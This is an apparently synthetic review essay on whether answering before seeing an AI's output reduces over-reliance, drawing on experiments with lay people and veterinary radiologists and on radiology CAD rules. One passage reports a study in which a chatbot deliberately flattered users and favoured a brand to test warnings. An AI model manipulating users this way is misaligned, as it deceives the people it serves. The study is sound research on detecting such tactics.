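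Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people tend to give an algorithm a constant weight, whether or not they know something valuable that it lacks. The researchers call this naïve advice weighting. People therefore follow the algorithm too closely when they do know something and not closely enough when they don't. In the first experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. They showed the expected bias, which raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

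The number of bedrooms is one example, because the two-feature apartment model doesn't use it. Anna can see that the apartment has only one bedroom, but she needs to work out how much that should change the price, and she can't do that by averaging two prices.

Balakrishnan and colleagues had some success in getting people to consider what they knew that the algorithm didn't. Feature transparency, which lets people see what the algorithm takes into account, reduced prediction error by 25%, even when the algorithm was a black box. In another experiment, they steered people away from averaging their own prediction with the algorithm's and towards using their private information only to decide how far to depart from it, and error fell by 34%. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes a similar approach for systems that use human judgement as an input. The designer asks people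 how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use, instead of asking them for a full forecast. The paper proves, for simplified models, that this gives more accurate predictions because human judgement contains random error.

Asking for an adjustment to the model's price is a serious alternative to predicting first. An adjustment isolates what Anna knows about bedrooms, whereas a full price also includes all her uncertainty about Manhattan. But she has to see the model's price, or at least know how the model works, before she can say how much to change it, and that reintroduces anchoring.

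A group can have an average weight of 0.5 even if nobody in it averages their own estimate with the advice. Himmelstein and Budescu model people as sometimes declining advice, sometimes adopting it and sometimes compromising. In Yaniv's first study, 58% of the weights were 0.3 or less and 22% were 0.7 or more. If half of a group ignored the model on the three-bathroom apartment and half copied it, the average price would look like a compromise, although half the group had avoided the mistake. Researchers have to look at individual answers to tell whether people compromised.

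### Real and imaginary broken legs

In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl described what became known as the broken-leg problem. In his example, a formula based on a man's habits gives a high probability that he will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, so a person can do better in this case. But people who are free to overrule a formula also mistake ordinary cases for exceptions.

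Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, reanalysed data from a 2018 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. In one condition, people who had chosen to use a forecasting model could change ten of its forecasts, and their changes increased the error. In another condition, which allowed only limited adjustments, the changes made no difference on average. The researchers had not planted any unusual cases that the model would miss, so the study shows the harm of treating ordinary cases as exceptions but gave people little chance to catch real ones.

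Whether it helps to let people overrule a model depends on how common real exceptions are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 apartments are outliers, and Anna flags 90% of the outliers and 10% of the ordinary apartments. She flags 18 outliers and 98 ordinary apartments, so about five out of six of her flags are wrong. If correcting an outlier improves its price estimate by $600,000, she still does more good than harm as long as each needless correction makes an estimate worse by less than about $110,000.

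Predicting first may lead people to see more exceptions that aren't there, because their own answer will differ from the model's on nearly every case. When first answers are as rough as the unaided prices in the first apartment experiment, a large gap will often mean only that the person guessed badly. A large gap is a much better sign of an unusual case when the person is an expert whose first answers are usually close to correct.

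### Anchoring or sensible updating?

Researchers often say that a person who follows a model's wrong answer has anchored on it. Collins objects that the word implies a mistake in reasoning where there may be none. In a classic experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people saw a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. The number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question, so it should not have affected their estimates. But the output of a model that is usually right is good evidence, and people who move towards it may be updating their beliefs reasonably.

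Collins argues against a 2022 paper by Rastogi and colleagues, in which participants predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose training examples to match. In the second experiment, the AI was actually about 60% accurate on the main task, similar to people working alone. When the AI was wrong, people with its help did worse than people without it, which the researchers attributed to anchoring bias.

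But someone who believed the 85% figure had good reason to defer. Suppose a participant is right 60% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the AI. There are only two possible answers, so when they disagree, one of them must be right:

P(AI is right, given disagreement) = (0.85 × 0.40) / (0.85 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60) ≈ 0.79

The AI would be right in about four disagreements out of five. A participant who followed the AI every time would often be wrong in this experiment, but only because the researchers had overstated its accuracy.

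Collins also noticed that every condition that made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations made them less likely to follow right ones too, and overall performance hardly changed. He thinks people usually adjust their predictions too little towards a good model's, and he cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two did alone.

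His objection also applies to the apartments. Staying close to $1.5 million was reasonable for anyone who hadn't noticed the layout. If so, the solution is to help people notice the layout, and making them warier of the model in general would only worsen their price estimates for ordinary apartments.

Still, updating can't be the whole explanation, because people in experiments have shifted towards advice even after learning that it was useless, as they did with the wheel. If people were only updating, how far they moved should depend on how good they thought the advice was. Schweickart found that it largely did, mostly because people more often adopted a figure outright when it came from a credible source.

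A person who updates perfectly should reach the same final estimate whether she sees the model's output before or after making her own, because the evidence is the same. But in the age guesses that Rader and colleagues collected, the order changed the final answers. Either the advice acted as an anchor or people looked at the photographs differently after seeing it. To tell which, researchers could have everyone study each case for the same time and list its features, changing only whether the output appears before or after the person's own estimate. If the order still affected the answers, that would point to anchoring. If it didn't, a difference in how people inspected the cases would be the better explanation.

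### Less effort and fewer admissions of ignorance

The inspection explanation depends on people looking less carefully once they have the model's answer. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* with online participants who classified statements as true or false. In results updated in January 2026, they report that participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, but that this had only a small effect on the quality of the information participants gathered themselves. Participants also gave the AI too little weight, almost entirely because they overrated their own information.

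In most cases, seeing a model's output first may not reduce people's effort much, so asking for their prediction beforehand may restore little. It could also make them more confident in what they already think. Outliers might be different, because an average across many statements could hide a large drop in effort on the few where a careful look would have changed the answer.

Seeing an answer can also make people less willing to say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, and participants could decline to answer any question. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, while people who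 could consult it declined 3%. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in the concurrent format, the share of questions people declined fell from 35% to 1%.

In the experiment that measured confidence, access to the AI raised people's confidence from 30 to 76 when they had no money at stake, while their share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Paying people for right answers and charging them for wrong ones made them consult the AI less and improved their accuracy, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

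None of the five experiments required people to answer before seeing the advice, so they don't show whether predicting first would preserve these doubts. It might, if people could record "I don't know" as their first answer. A form that accepts only a price would make Anna replace her uncertainty with a number, which she might then defend.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that people who could not form their own estimate used other people's opinions more accurately than those who could. Having no first answer to protect helped them when the advice was good, but it would be a handicap with the three-bathroom apartment, because a person without her own estimate would have nothing to compare with the $1.5 million prediction.

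## Does answering first reduce acceptance of wrong advice in controlled experiments?

In experiments with lay people, delaying a model's answer or making people answer first has often reduced their acceptance of wrong advice. These steps also tend to make people reject more correct advice, so overall accuracy hardly changes. Few of these experiments isolate the effect of answering first, and the clearest improvement comes from an experiment in which the AI was never wrong.

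Early results conflicted. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) had online workers use an algorithm to help them make predictions, such as whether a borrower would default on a loan. Requiring them to make their own prediction first helped slightly. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) had lay people predict whether offenders would be rearrested, and found no difference between answering first and seeing the algorithm's prediction first.

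Neither task gave people much chance to spot the algorithm's mistakes. If an algorithm rates a borrower as safe and the borrower later defaults, the application may have contained no sign that this would happen. Answering first might still protect people from anchoring in such a task, but examining the case more closely will rarely show them which predictions are wrong.

### A mistake people could see

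In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) used a task in which the mistakes were visible. They showed online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. Workers chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for each.

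In a quarter of the questions, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. For example, on a plate of rice and broccoli, it would overlook the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli, although anyone who looked at the plate could see the rice.

The researchers analysed data from 199 people. Each person answered 12 scored questions with each of two designs, chosen at random from six. One design had no AI. Two were concurrent, showing the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain. The other three were cognitive forcing functions. In one, people waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in another they had to click a button to see it. In the third, which the researchers call "update", people answered without help, then saw the suggestion and could revise their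 answer.

| | No AI | Concurrent designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrates, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient to replace | no advice | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Also chose the best replacement when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

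On questions where the AI's suggestion was wrong, people without AI found the main source of carbohydrates about half the time. People in the concurrent designs, who saw the wrong suggestion immediately, found it one time in 12. The forcing designs closed a little under half of this gap.

The figures in the last column combine all three forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three on any measure, and they don't report a separate average for the people who answered first. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that answering first works better or worse than making people wait 30 seconds. It also doesn't show that the designs were equally effective, because the analysis of wrong advice covered only 663 answers across five designs, and about 130 per design is too few to detect a modest difference.

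Still, the pooled result suggests that many people who answered first abandoned a correct answer. If their first answers were as good as those of people without AI, about 49% would have been right on the questions where the AI then gave wrong advice. If their final accuracy was close to the pooled 27%, nearly half of the people who first chose the right ingredient must have switched to a wrong one after seeing the AI's advice.

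### What happened when the AI was right?

The forcing designs improved answers to the wrong-advice questions but had no significant effect on accuracy across all questions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) attributes the lack of an overall effect to the designs also reducing reliance on correct predictions.

The averages in the table allow a rough estimate of this loss. Three of every 12 questions had wrong advice, so accuracy across all questions is a quarter of the accuracy on those plus three quarters of the accuracy on the rest. For finding the main source of carbohydrates, this gives

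concurrent: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 0.72

forcing: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 = 0.67

So the forcing designs raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. If *g* is the gain, *l* is the loss and *a* is the share of questions on which the AI is right, the change in overall accuracy is

(1 − *a*) × *g* − *a* × *l*

With *a* = 0.75, this comes to about one point. If the gain and loss stayed the same, a forcing design would leave people almost four points worse off with an AI that was right 95% of the time. The break-even point is an AI that is right about 79% of the time (19/24). These figures are approximate because the published averages are rounded, and people would probably behave differently with a better AI. But the calculation shows why a format can reduce over-reliance substantially without improving decisions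 overall. Such a format may still be worth using where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

The forcing designs lowered satisfaction less than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. On five-point scales, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the concurrent ones (2.95 against 2.64), but not more difficult. The differences in trust (3.72 against 3.91) and in willingness to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) were not significant. The evidence for a trade-off is mainly that people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. Someone who trusts an AI more will probably also follow it more, whatever the format, so these correlations don't show that forcing people to think makes them dislike a system.

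### Two brain teasers and an AI that was always right

*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) reports the largest recent improvement from answering first. The study analysed data from 130 people in the UK who attempted two well-known puzzles, each with five possible answers. In the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The Monty Hall problem asks whether a game-show contestant should switch doors after the host opens a losing one.

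The researchers randomly assigned people to work without help, to have ChatGPT available from the start, or to answer first and then see the same puzzle again with ChatGPT available. The first answer was optional, but people skipped it only once.

| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 50 | 33% |
| ChatGPT available from the start | 41 | 49% |
| Answered first, before ChatGPT was available | 39 | 38% |
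| Same people, after ChatGPT was available | 39 | 67% |

The difference between 67% (52 of 78 answers correct) and 49% (40 of 82) was statistically significant (p = 0.029), though each participant had only two puzzles.

The researchers prepared ChatGPT's answers in advance, and all of them were right, so the experiment cannot show whether answering first helps people resist a wrong answer. Hussein Keke and colleagues acknowledge that it excludes over-reliance and automation bias. People who answered first did make better use of good advice, so answering first reduced under-reliance, the opposite of what happened with the meals.

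The comparison group also differed from a standard concurrent format, because people had to click one of three ready-made prompts to see ChatGPT's answer instead of seeing it alongside the puzzle. The 41 people in that group opened 26 responses between them, so at least 15 never saw an answer from ChatGPT. The 39 people who answered first opened 52 responses.

People who answered first may therefore have done better mainly because they consulted ChatGPT more. The researchers think that trying the puzzle first helped people notice a conflict between their intuition and other possible answers, which led them to seek help. A simpler explanation is that people saw the same puzzle again, this time with buttons, and assumed that their first answer was wrong or that they were supposed to click. To separate these explanations, the researchers could have shown one group the puzzle twice without asking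 for an answer the first time. They could also have shown another group ChatGPT's answer automatically, to test whether answering first has any benefit among people who have all read the advice.

### Asking for advice on faces

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested advice on demand from a real model, including its actual mistakes. Participants judged whether two photographs of faces showed the same person. The model was right on 92.5% of the pairs, but the researchers told participants only that it could be wrong.

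In Experiment 1a, 80 people judged 160 pairs of photographs each. For half of each person's pairs, the model's answer appeared with the photographs. For the other half, people had to press a key to see the answer, which they did 27% of the time. The researchers varied the order of the two formats.

The format did not significantly affect overall performance. When the model was right, the odds of a correct decision (the ratio of correct to incorrect decisions) were 13% lower with advice on demand, which was just significant (p = 0.049). When the model was wrong, the odds were about 40% higher with advice on demand, but not significantly so. Each person saw only six wrong predictions in each format, which Kokje and colleagues suspect was too few to detect a difference.

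The trade-off is clearer if we separate the pairs on which people asked for advice from those on which they didn't. When the model was wrong, people who hadn't asked had almost twice the odds of being right that people had in the concurrent format. People who had asked did no better than in the concurrent format, and their average performance was the lowest of all. So people avoided the wrong advice by not seeing it, and looking at the photographs first didn't noticeably help them reject wrong advice once they had asked for it.

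When the model was right, people did better than in the concurrent format if they asked for its advice and worse if they didn't. These comparisons are less reliable than the overall one because people chose when to ask. They presumably asked about pairs they found hard, so the pairs with and without advice also differed in difficulty.

In Experiment 1b, 77 people always saw the model's answer but could request a similarity rating, the model's percentage score for how alike the two faces were. Overall performance was again no better than when the rating appeared automatically. When the model's answer was right, people who requested the rating were less accurate than people who saw it automatically. They also agreed with the model less often. The researchers think that people asked for advice when they were undecided, but asked for a similarity rating when they already doubted the advice.

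If so, the requests for ratings give some indication of when people became suspicious. They requested a rating for 20% of the wrong answers and 12% of the right ones, so their doubts were only weakly related to the model's mistakes. With a model that is right 92.5% of the time, these rates imply that only about 12% of the requests concerned a wrong answer, so a person who rejected every answer she wanted to check would mostly reject right ones.

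Neither experiment required people to answer before seeing the model's answer. Kokje and colleagues required this in a third experiment, but they showed the model's answer only when it differed from the person's, so that experiment tested conditional display.

### Forcing steps that don't ask for a first answer

Researchers have had mixed results with many other ways to interrupt quick acceptance. *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition* (Vejandla and colleagues, 2026) tested three forcing steps with 373 people who made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. None reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations, according to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026). This is evidence against the idea that forcing steps work in general, but it applies to answering first only to the extent that answering first works in the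 same way.

In an experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation. The chatbot used manipulative tactics, such as flattering the user or favouring a particular brand. Without a warning, people followed 71.7% of the recommendations that involved these tactics. A warning at the moment a tactic appeared cut this to 53.7%. There was no sign that also having to write a response to the warning helped, as people in that group followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other figures.

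People could also flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% of them flagged none of the manipulative messages. The warning without a written response changed what people did, but the researchers found no matching increase in how often people flagged messages or in how aware of the manipulation they said they had been. Some people may have noticed a tactic without flagging it. Even so, someone who measured only compliance would have concluded that the warning made people more aware of the manipulation, which the other two measures don't support.

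Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared forcing functions in AI-assisted writing. The AI produced a plan and a draft, and 214 people judged whether its work was ready to use. Before reviewing the draft, some answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some answered what-if questions about changing a key step, some answered both sets, and a control group answered neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental load. Adding the what-if questions brought no further benefit and may have done harm. People still considered the what-if questions more helpful, so their opinion of a forcing function is a poor guide to whether it works.

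These questions are about the AI's plan, so people answer them after seeing some of its output. They are meant to get people to examine what the AI has done, whereas answering first gets people to form a view without it. Someone reviewing a long draft can hardly write her own version first, but she can identify the plan's assumptions. For the three-bathroom apartment, the equivalent would be to ask what assumption about a third bathroom is built into the formula, which would expose the mistake more directly than asking for a price.

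Both papers cite the meal experiment as support for forcing functions, but their descriptions don't quite match what it tested. Ghosh and colleagues write that it required people to consider why the AI might be wrong, but none of the three designs did. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe forcing functions as withholding information or requiring a judgement first, and say they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. Only one of the three designs required a judgement first, and readers can't tell from the pooled result how much that design contributed.

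### When everyone answers first

Raees and Papangelis found in their review that most reliance experiments ask every participant for an answer before showing the model's advice. The control groups in those experiments therefore also answer first.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) is a typical example. It asked 348 people to predict someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Everyone made a prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then made a final prediction. People over-relied on the AIs when they largely agreed with one another, while a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. Because everyone answered before seeing the advice, the over-reliance might have been worse or no different without that first prediction.

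In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. People estimated how likely each of two answers was to be right, then saw GPT-4's answer and researched the question online. Half also received guidance from GPT-4 on what to research. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, including answers that were wrong.

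People in Recchia and colleagues' experiment gave their own estimate first and had time to check the model's claims, yet they still moved towards its mistakes. Because the experiment was testing the research guidance, it had no group that saw the model's answer without giving an estimate first. The result therefore shows that giving an estimate first doesn't prevent over-reliance, but not whether it reduces it.

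If answering first reduces over-reliance, experiments in which every participant answers first underestimate how much over-reliance occurs in ordinary products, which usually show the output immediately. They may also underestimate the value of other remedies. For example, explanations and answering first might both work by making people look at the case again. An experiment that adds explanations for people who have already answered may then find no benefit, even though the explanations would have helped people who saw the output immediately.

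The meal experiment included a group with no AI, so the researchers could measure the harm from wrong advice without needing anyone's first answer, by comparing the groups' final answers to the same questions. People without AI found the main source of carbohydrates 49% of the time. Wrong advice lowered that rate by 41 percentage points in the concurrent designs and by 22 in the forcing designs.

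It does not show which people changed their minds, though. To learn that too, researchers can randomly assign people to three groups: one without a model, one with the concurrent format and one that answers first. Final answers show how much each format helps or harms, and comparing the third group's first and final answers shows who switched. If that group's first answers are worse than the answers of the group without a model, people may be treating the first answer as a formality because they know help is coming. The puzzle experiment had roughly these three groups and showed no sign of this. First answers were right 38% of the time, compared with 33% for people who never got help.

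### Why the results differ

The experiments in which the AI was sometimes wrong suggest a modest reduction in over-reliance, with some increase in under-reliance. The evidence for the reduction is strongest for the pooled forcing designs in the meal experiment and weaker for advice on demand. No experiment here shows that requiring a first answer, when analyzed separately, makes lay people more likely to reject a wrong output. The puzzle experiment did not show the increase in under-reliance, but it was also the only one in which following the advice was always correct and people had to be persuaded to look at it.

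Under-reliance is a predictable side effect of answering first when people know less than the model. In the meal experiment, people without AI chose the right ingredient to replace in about 40% of the questions the AI got right and 49% of those it got wrong. These figures imply that when the AI and an unaided person disagreed, the AI would have been right at least 64% of the time and the person about 20%, with both wrong in the rest. For most people, then, a first answer that conflicted with the AI's was usually wrong, so anyone who treated every conflict as a reason to distrust the AI would have done badly.

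Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people answered factual questions by talking to a language model, and found that people who had longer conversations were less likely to end up with the right answer. They suggest that some of the benefit of working with the model may come from a simple rule, in which people answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest. Requiring a first answer might help people apply this rule by showing them whether they know the answer. But someone who follows it won't catch the model's mistakes on questions she can't answer, and such questions become more common as people use models for harder work.

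Effort probably explains some of the variation too. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, and that forcing functions work by changing how much effort is needed. Across its five studies, with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking easier than doing the task alone, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues. On this view, someone who has answered first has already done most of the work of checking, because she only has to compare two answers. Answering first should therefore help most when people can tell the right answer by looking at the case, as with rice on a plate, and least when they can't, as with predictions of who will be rearrested.

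People also differ in how willing they are to make the effort. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition and measure it by asking people how much they enjoy demanding mental work. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants at the median and concluded that the forcing designs mostly helped people with a high need for cognition. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites this finding as a reason to consider the trait when adapting an AI's support to individual users. In the psychiatric experiment, the forcing steps likewise failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

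But in the meal experiment, people with a low need for cognition benefited nearly as much as those with a high need at spotting the AI's mistake, though they were less successful at working out what to do about it. When the AI was wrong about the main source of carbohydrates, the forcing designs raised the share of people who identified it correctly from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The share who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group, where the change was not significant.

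People with a high need for cognition also trusted the forcing designs less than the concurrent designs and were less willing to use them often. The half with a lower need for cognition showed no significant difference. This is a little surprising, since one might expect people who enjoy thinking to mind these designs least. Perhaps they noticed more of the AI's mistakes when they had to think, and liked the system less as a result.

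None of these experiments varied both the stakes and the format. In the meal experiment, people earned $2.50, and the best performer in each batch got another $3. Doctors and loan officers have much more at stake. Money can affect reliance even when the format stays the same, as it did when Marcoccia and colleagues asked people about films. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in medicine and law to be more willing to accept this kind of extra effort, and consumers to abandon systems that require it. Professionals also give better first answers, which could matter more than their willingness to make the effort.

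## What happens when professionals answer first?

Professionals who answer before seeing a model's output seem to change their answers very rarely. In the most direct test, radiologists who answered first agreed with an AI slightly less often than radiologists who saw its output from the start, and they were no more accurate overall. Licences for radiology software have still often required users to answer first. The evidence for that requirement is somewhat better for software that points out places to look.

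### Nineteen radiologists and forty dogs

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the concurrent and predict-first formats among 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company that was considering the AI for everyday use. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs. For each X-ray, they marked each of 33 possible findings as present or absent, estimated how likely it was, and said whether they would want a colleague's opinion. Eleven saw the AI's output alongside the X-ray. The other eight answered first, then clicked a button to see the output and could revise their answers.

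The AI gave a confidence level for each finding and flagged those at 60% or higher with a red triangle. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of 10 to 13 other radiologists had marked it. They deliberately included many X-rays on which those radiologists had disagreed.

By this standard, only 91 of the 1,320 possible findings were present. The form started with every finding marked absent, so someone who changed nothing would have been right 93% of the time. The AI was right 94% of the time, the concurrent group 91% and the group that answered first 90%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of performance, and the flagged findings are more informative.

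Only 52% of the AI's flags were correct. The concurrent group marked 71% of flagged findings as present, and the group that answered first marked 65%. Fogliato and colleagues treated this difference as significant (one-sided p = 0.07) because they had set their threshold at 0.1. Almost all of the difference came from findings that the lead radiologist considered non-critical (76% versus 65%). For critical findings, which need immediate care, the rates were 67% and 65%. Perhaps the radiologists checked the X-ray carefully for critical findings whatever the AI showed, so answering first made less difference.

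### A jump at 60%

Findings get a red triangle once the AI's confidence reaches 60%, although 60% means nearly the same thing as 59%. The share of findings that radiologists marked as present jumped at this threshold, by an estimated 24 percentage points in the concurrent group and 11 in the group that answered first (p < 0.01 for the difference). If the triangles had no influence, the share should have risen smoothly with the AI's confidence. The difference between the groups is the strongest evidence in the study that the format changed how much the AI influenced people.

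The raw figures show the same pattern. When the AI's confidence was between 60% and 65%, the concurrent group marked 48% of findings as present, compared with 40% in the other group. When it was between 55% and 59%, the concurrent group marked fewer, 20% compared with 25%. A missing triangle may therefore have discouraged people from marking a finding, though a five-point difference could easily be chance in a study this small.

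The group that answered first had an 11-point jump, which is a little odd because its eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output. In 47 of those changes, they added a finding that the AI had flagged. These additions affected about 4% of the roughly 1,160 flagged findings they judged, which would hardly produce an 11-point jump unless most were close to the 60% threshold. Findings just above the threshold may have been easier to see than those just below it. Both groups looked at the same X-rays, so the 13-point difference between their jumps measures the format's effect better than either jump alone.

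### Seventy changes of mind

The 70 revisions were about 5% of the cases in which a radiologist's first answer conflicted with the AI's. By contrast, the online workers who priced apartments moved more than halfway towards the model on average. A yes-or-no answer can hide a small change of opinion, but the AI still had much less influence on the radiologists' final answers.

The radiologists might have done better to give the AI's answers more weight. Their final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings. The AI was wrong on 6% of all findings, and the radiologists were wrong on 10%. Because each finding was a yes-or-no question, one side of every disagreement had to be right, so these rounded figures imply that the AI was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements. "Right" here means agreeing with a majority of other radiologists, who often disagreed among themselves, so some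 of the outvoted radiologists may have been correct.

Radiologists who answered first seemed less likely to hesitate when the AI contradicted them. When they marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for the concurrent group. For critical findings, the rates were 9% and 22%. If noticing a disagreement with the AI made people more cautious, the group that answered first should have wanted a second opinion more often. The differences are uncertain because some radiologists never asked for one. Still, those who had already answered often spent very little time on the AI's output, and they showed no sign of treating a disagreement as a reason to start again.

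Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis is a kind of interruption, which takes mental effort that people prefer to avoid. The radiologists may also have anchored on their first answer. Either would explain why they seldom revised it, even if they had noticed nothing wrong with the AI's output.

Answering first did not take longer. The median time per X-ray was 139 seconds for the group that answered first and 152 seconds for the concurrent group, and the averages were almost identical, at 191 and 189 seconds. But the radiologists who answered first gave the AI a lower rating for speeding them up, 2.5 out of 7 compared with 4.2 in the concurrent group. They also found its advice useful for fewer X-rays, 17% compared with 36%. This may be because even a quick check seems like extra work after finishing a diagnosis.

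A median of 139 seconds for 33 findings is about four seconds each. The form started with every finding marked absent, so a recorded first answer could be a deliberate choice by the radiologist or an untouched default. A designer who wants a first answer to make people inspect the case would probably do better to start with blank fields, at least for the most important findings.

### When would answering first pay?

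Fogliato and colleagues report accuracy separately for right and wrong AI output on the findings where they expected radiologists to disagree least. The majority's answer is therefore most trustworthy on these findings. The table shows their results, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error is roughly how much a figure would vary if the researchers repeated the study with other radiologists. The standard errors of the differences are calculated from those of the two groups.

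| | Concurrent | Answered first | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% (1) | 94% (1) | −2 (1.4) |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% (2) | 66% (4) | +4 (4.5) |
| Marked an absent finding that the AI had flagged | 41% (3) | 36% (4) | −5 (5) |
| Missed a finding that the AI had failed to flag | 27% (4) | 25% (7) | −2 (8) |

Answering first gained four points of accuracy when the AI was wrong and lost two when it was right. By the same calculation as for the meal experiment, with *e* as the share of findings on which the AI is wrong, the overall change in accuracy is

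4*e* − 2(1 − *e*)

The change in accuracy is zero when the AI's error rate, *e*, is one-third, so answering first improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. A clinic would be unlikely to choose an AI with that error rate. The AI in this study was wrong on 6% of all findings, and at that rate answering first would lower accuracy by about 1.6 points.

If an AI is wrong 6% of the time, answering first is worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice does about eight times as much harm as rejecting right advice (0.94 × 2 divided by 0.06 × 4). Most errors of both kinds were false alarms. The group that answered first marked fewer absent findings that the AI had flagged, but more absent findings that the AI had correctly left unflagged. It is hard to see why one false alarm would do eight times as much harm as another. The ratio would be plausible if accepting wrong advice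 meant missing a disease and rejecting right advice meant ordering another scan.

These estimates are very uncertain. The gain of four points has a standard error of about 4.5, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of five points to a gain of 13. The loss of two points has a standard error of 1.4 and could also be zero. If both estimates were off by one standard error in favour of answering first, the break-even error rate would fall from 33% to about 6.5%, close to the AI's actual rate. If both were off by as much in the other direction, answering first would reduce accuracy whether the AI was right or wrong. Rounding alone could put the break-even rate anywhere between about 17% and 50%.

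The one-third figure is a best guess from very little data. The meal experiment gave a lower break-even rate of 21%, but it tested lay people and pooled three forcing designs.

The last row of the table is the study's closest measure of errors of omission. When the AI failed to flag a finding that was present, radiologists who answered first missed it 25% of the time, compared with 27% in the concurrent group. The standard error was about eight percentage points, so the study could not have detected even a fairly large improvement.

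The study has other weaknesses, some of which a larger sample would not fix. The radiologists had one image per dog and no clinical history, and they knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers. The researchers balanced the two groups for years of experience and previous work labelling X-rays for AI training. But with groups of 11 and 8, one or two unusually stubborn or trusting people could have noticeably affected the results.

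### Radiology's second-reader rule

Radiologists were using a form of the predict-first format long before the apartment experiments. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks places on a scan that may be abnormal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates CAD, and its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) distinguishes second-reader systems, which show their marks only after the radiologist has finished an ordinary reading, from concurrent ones.

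Licences for CAD most often require second-reader use, according to Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2015) in *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* (2021) describes one such product, certified for use as a second opinion.

The most likely reason for the rule is that early systems missed many cancers. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) tested CAD on mammograms that radiologists had originally passed as normal, including 31 from women later found to have cancer. The software marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31. It also put at least one mark on 82% of the mammograms from women without cancer. A radiologist who checked only the marked areas would have missed nearly half of these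 cancers and wasted time on many harmless spots.

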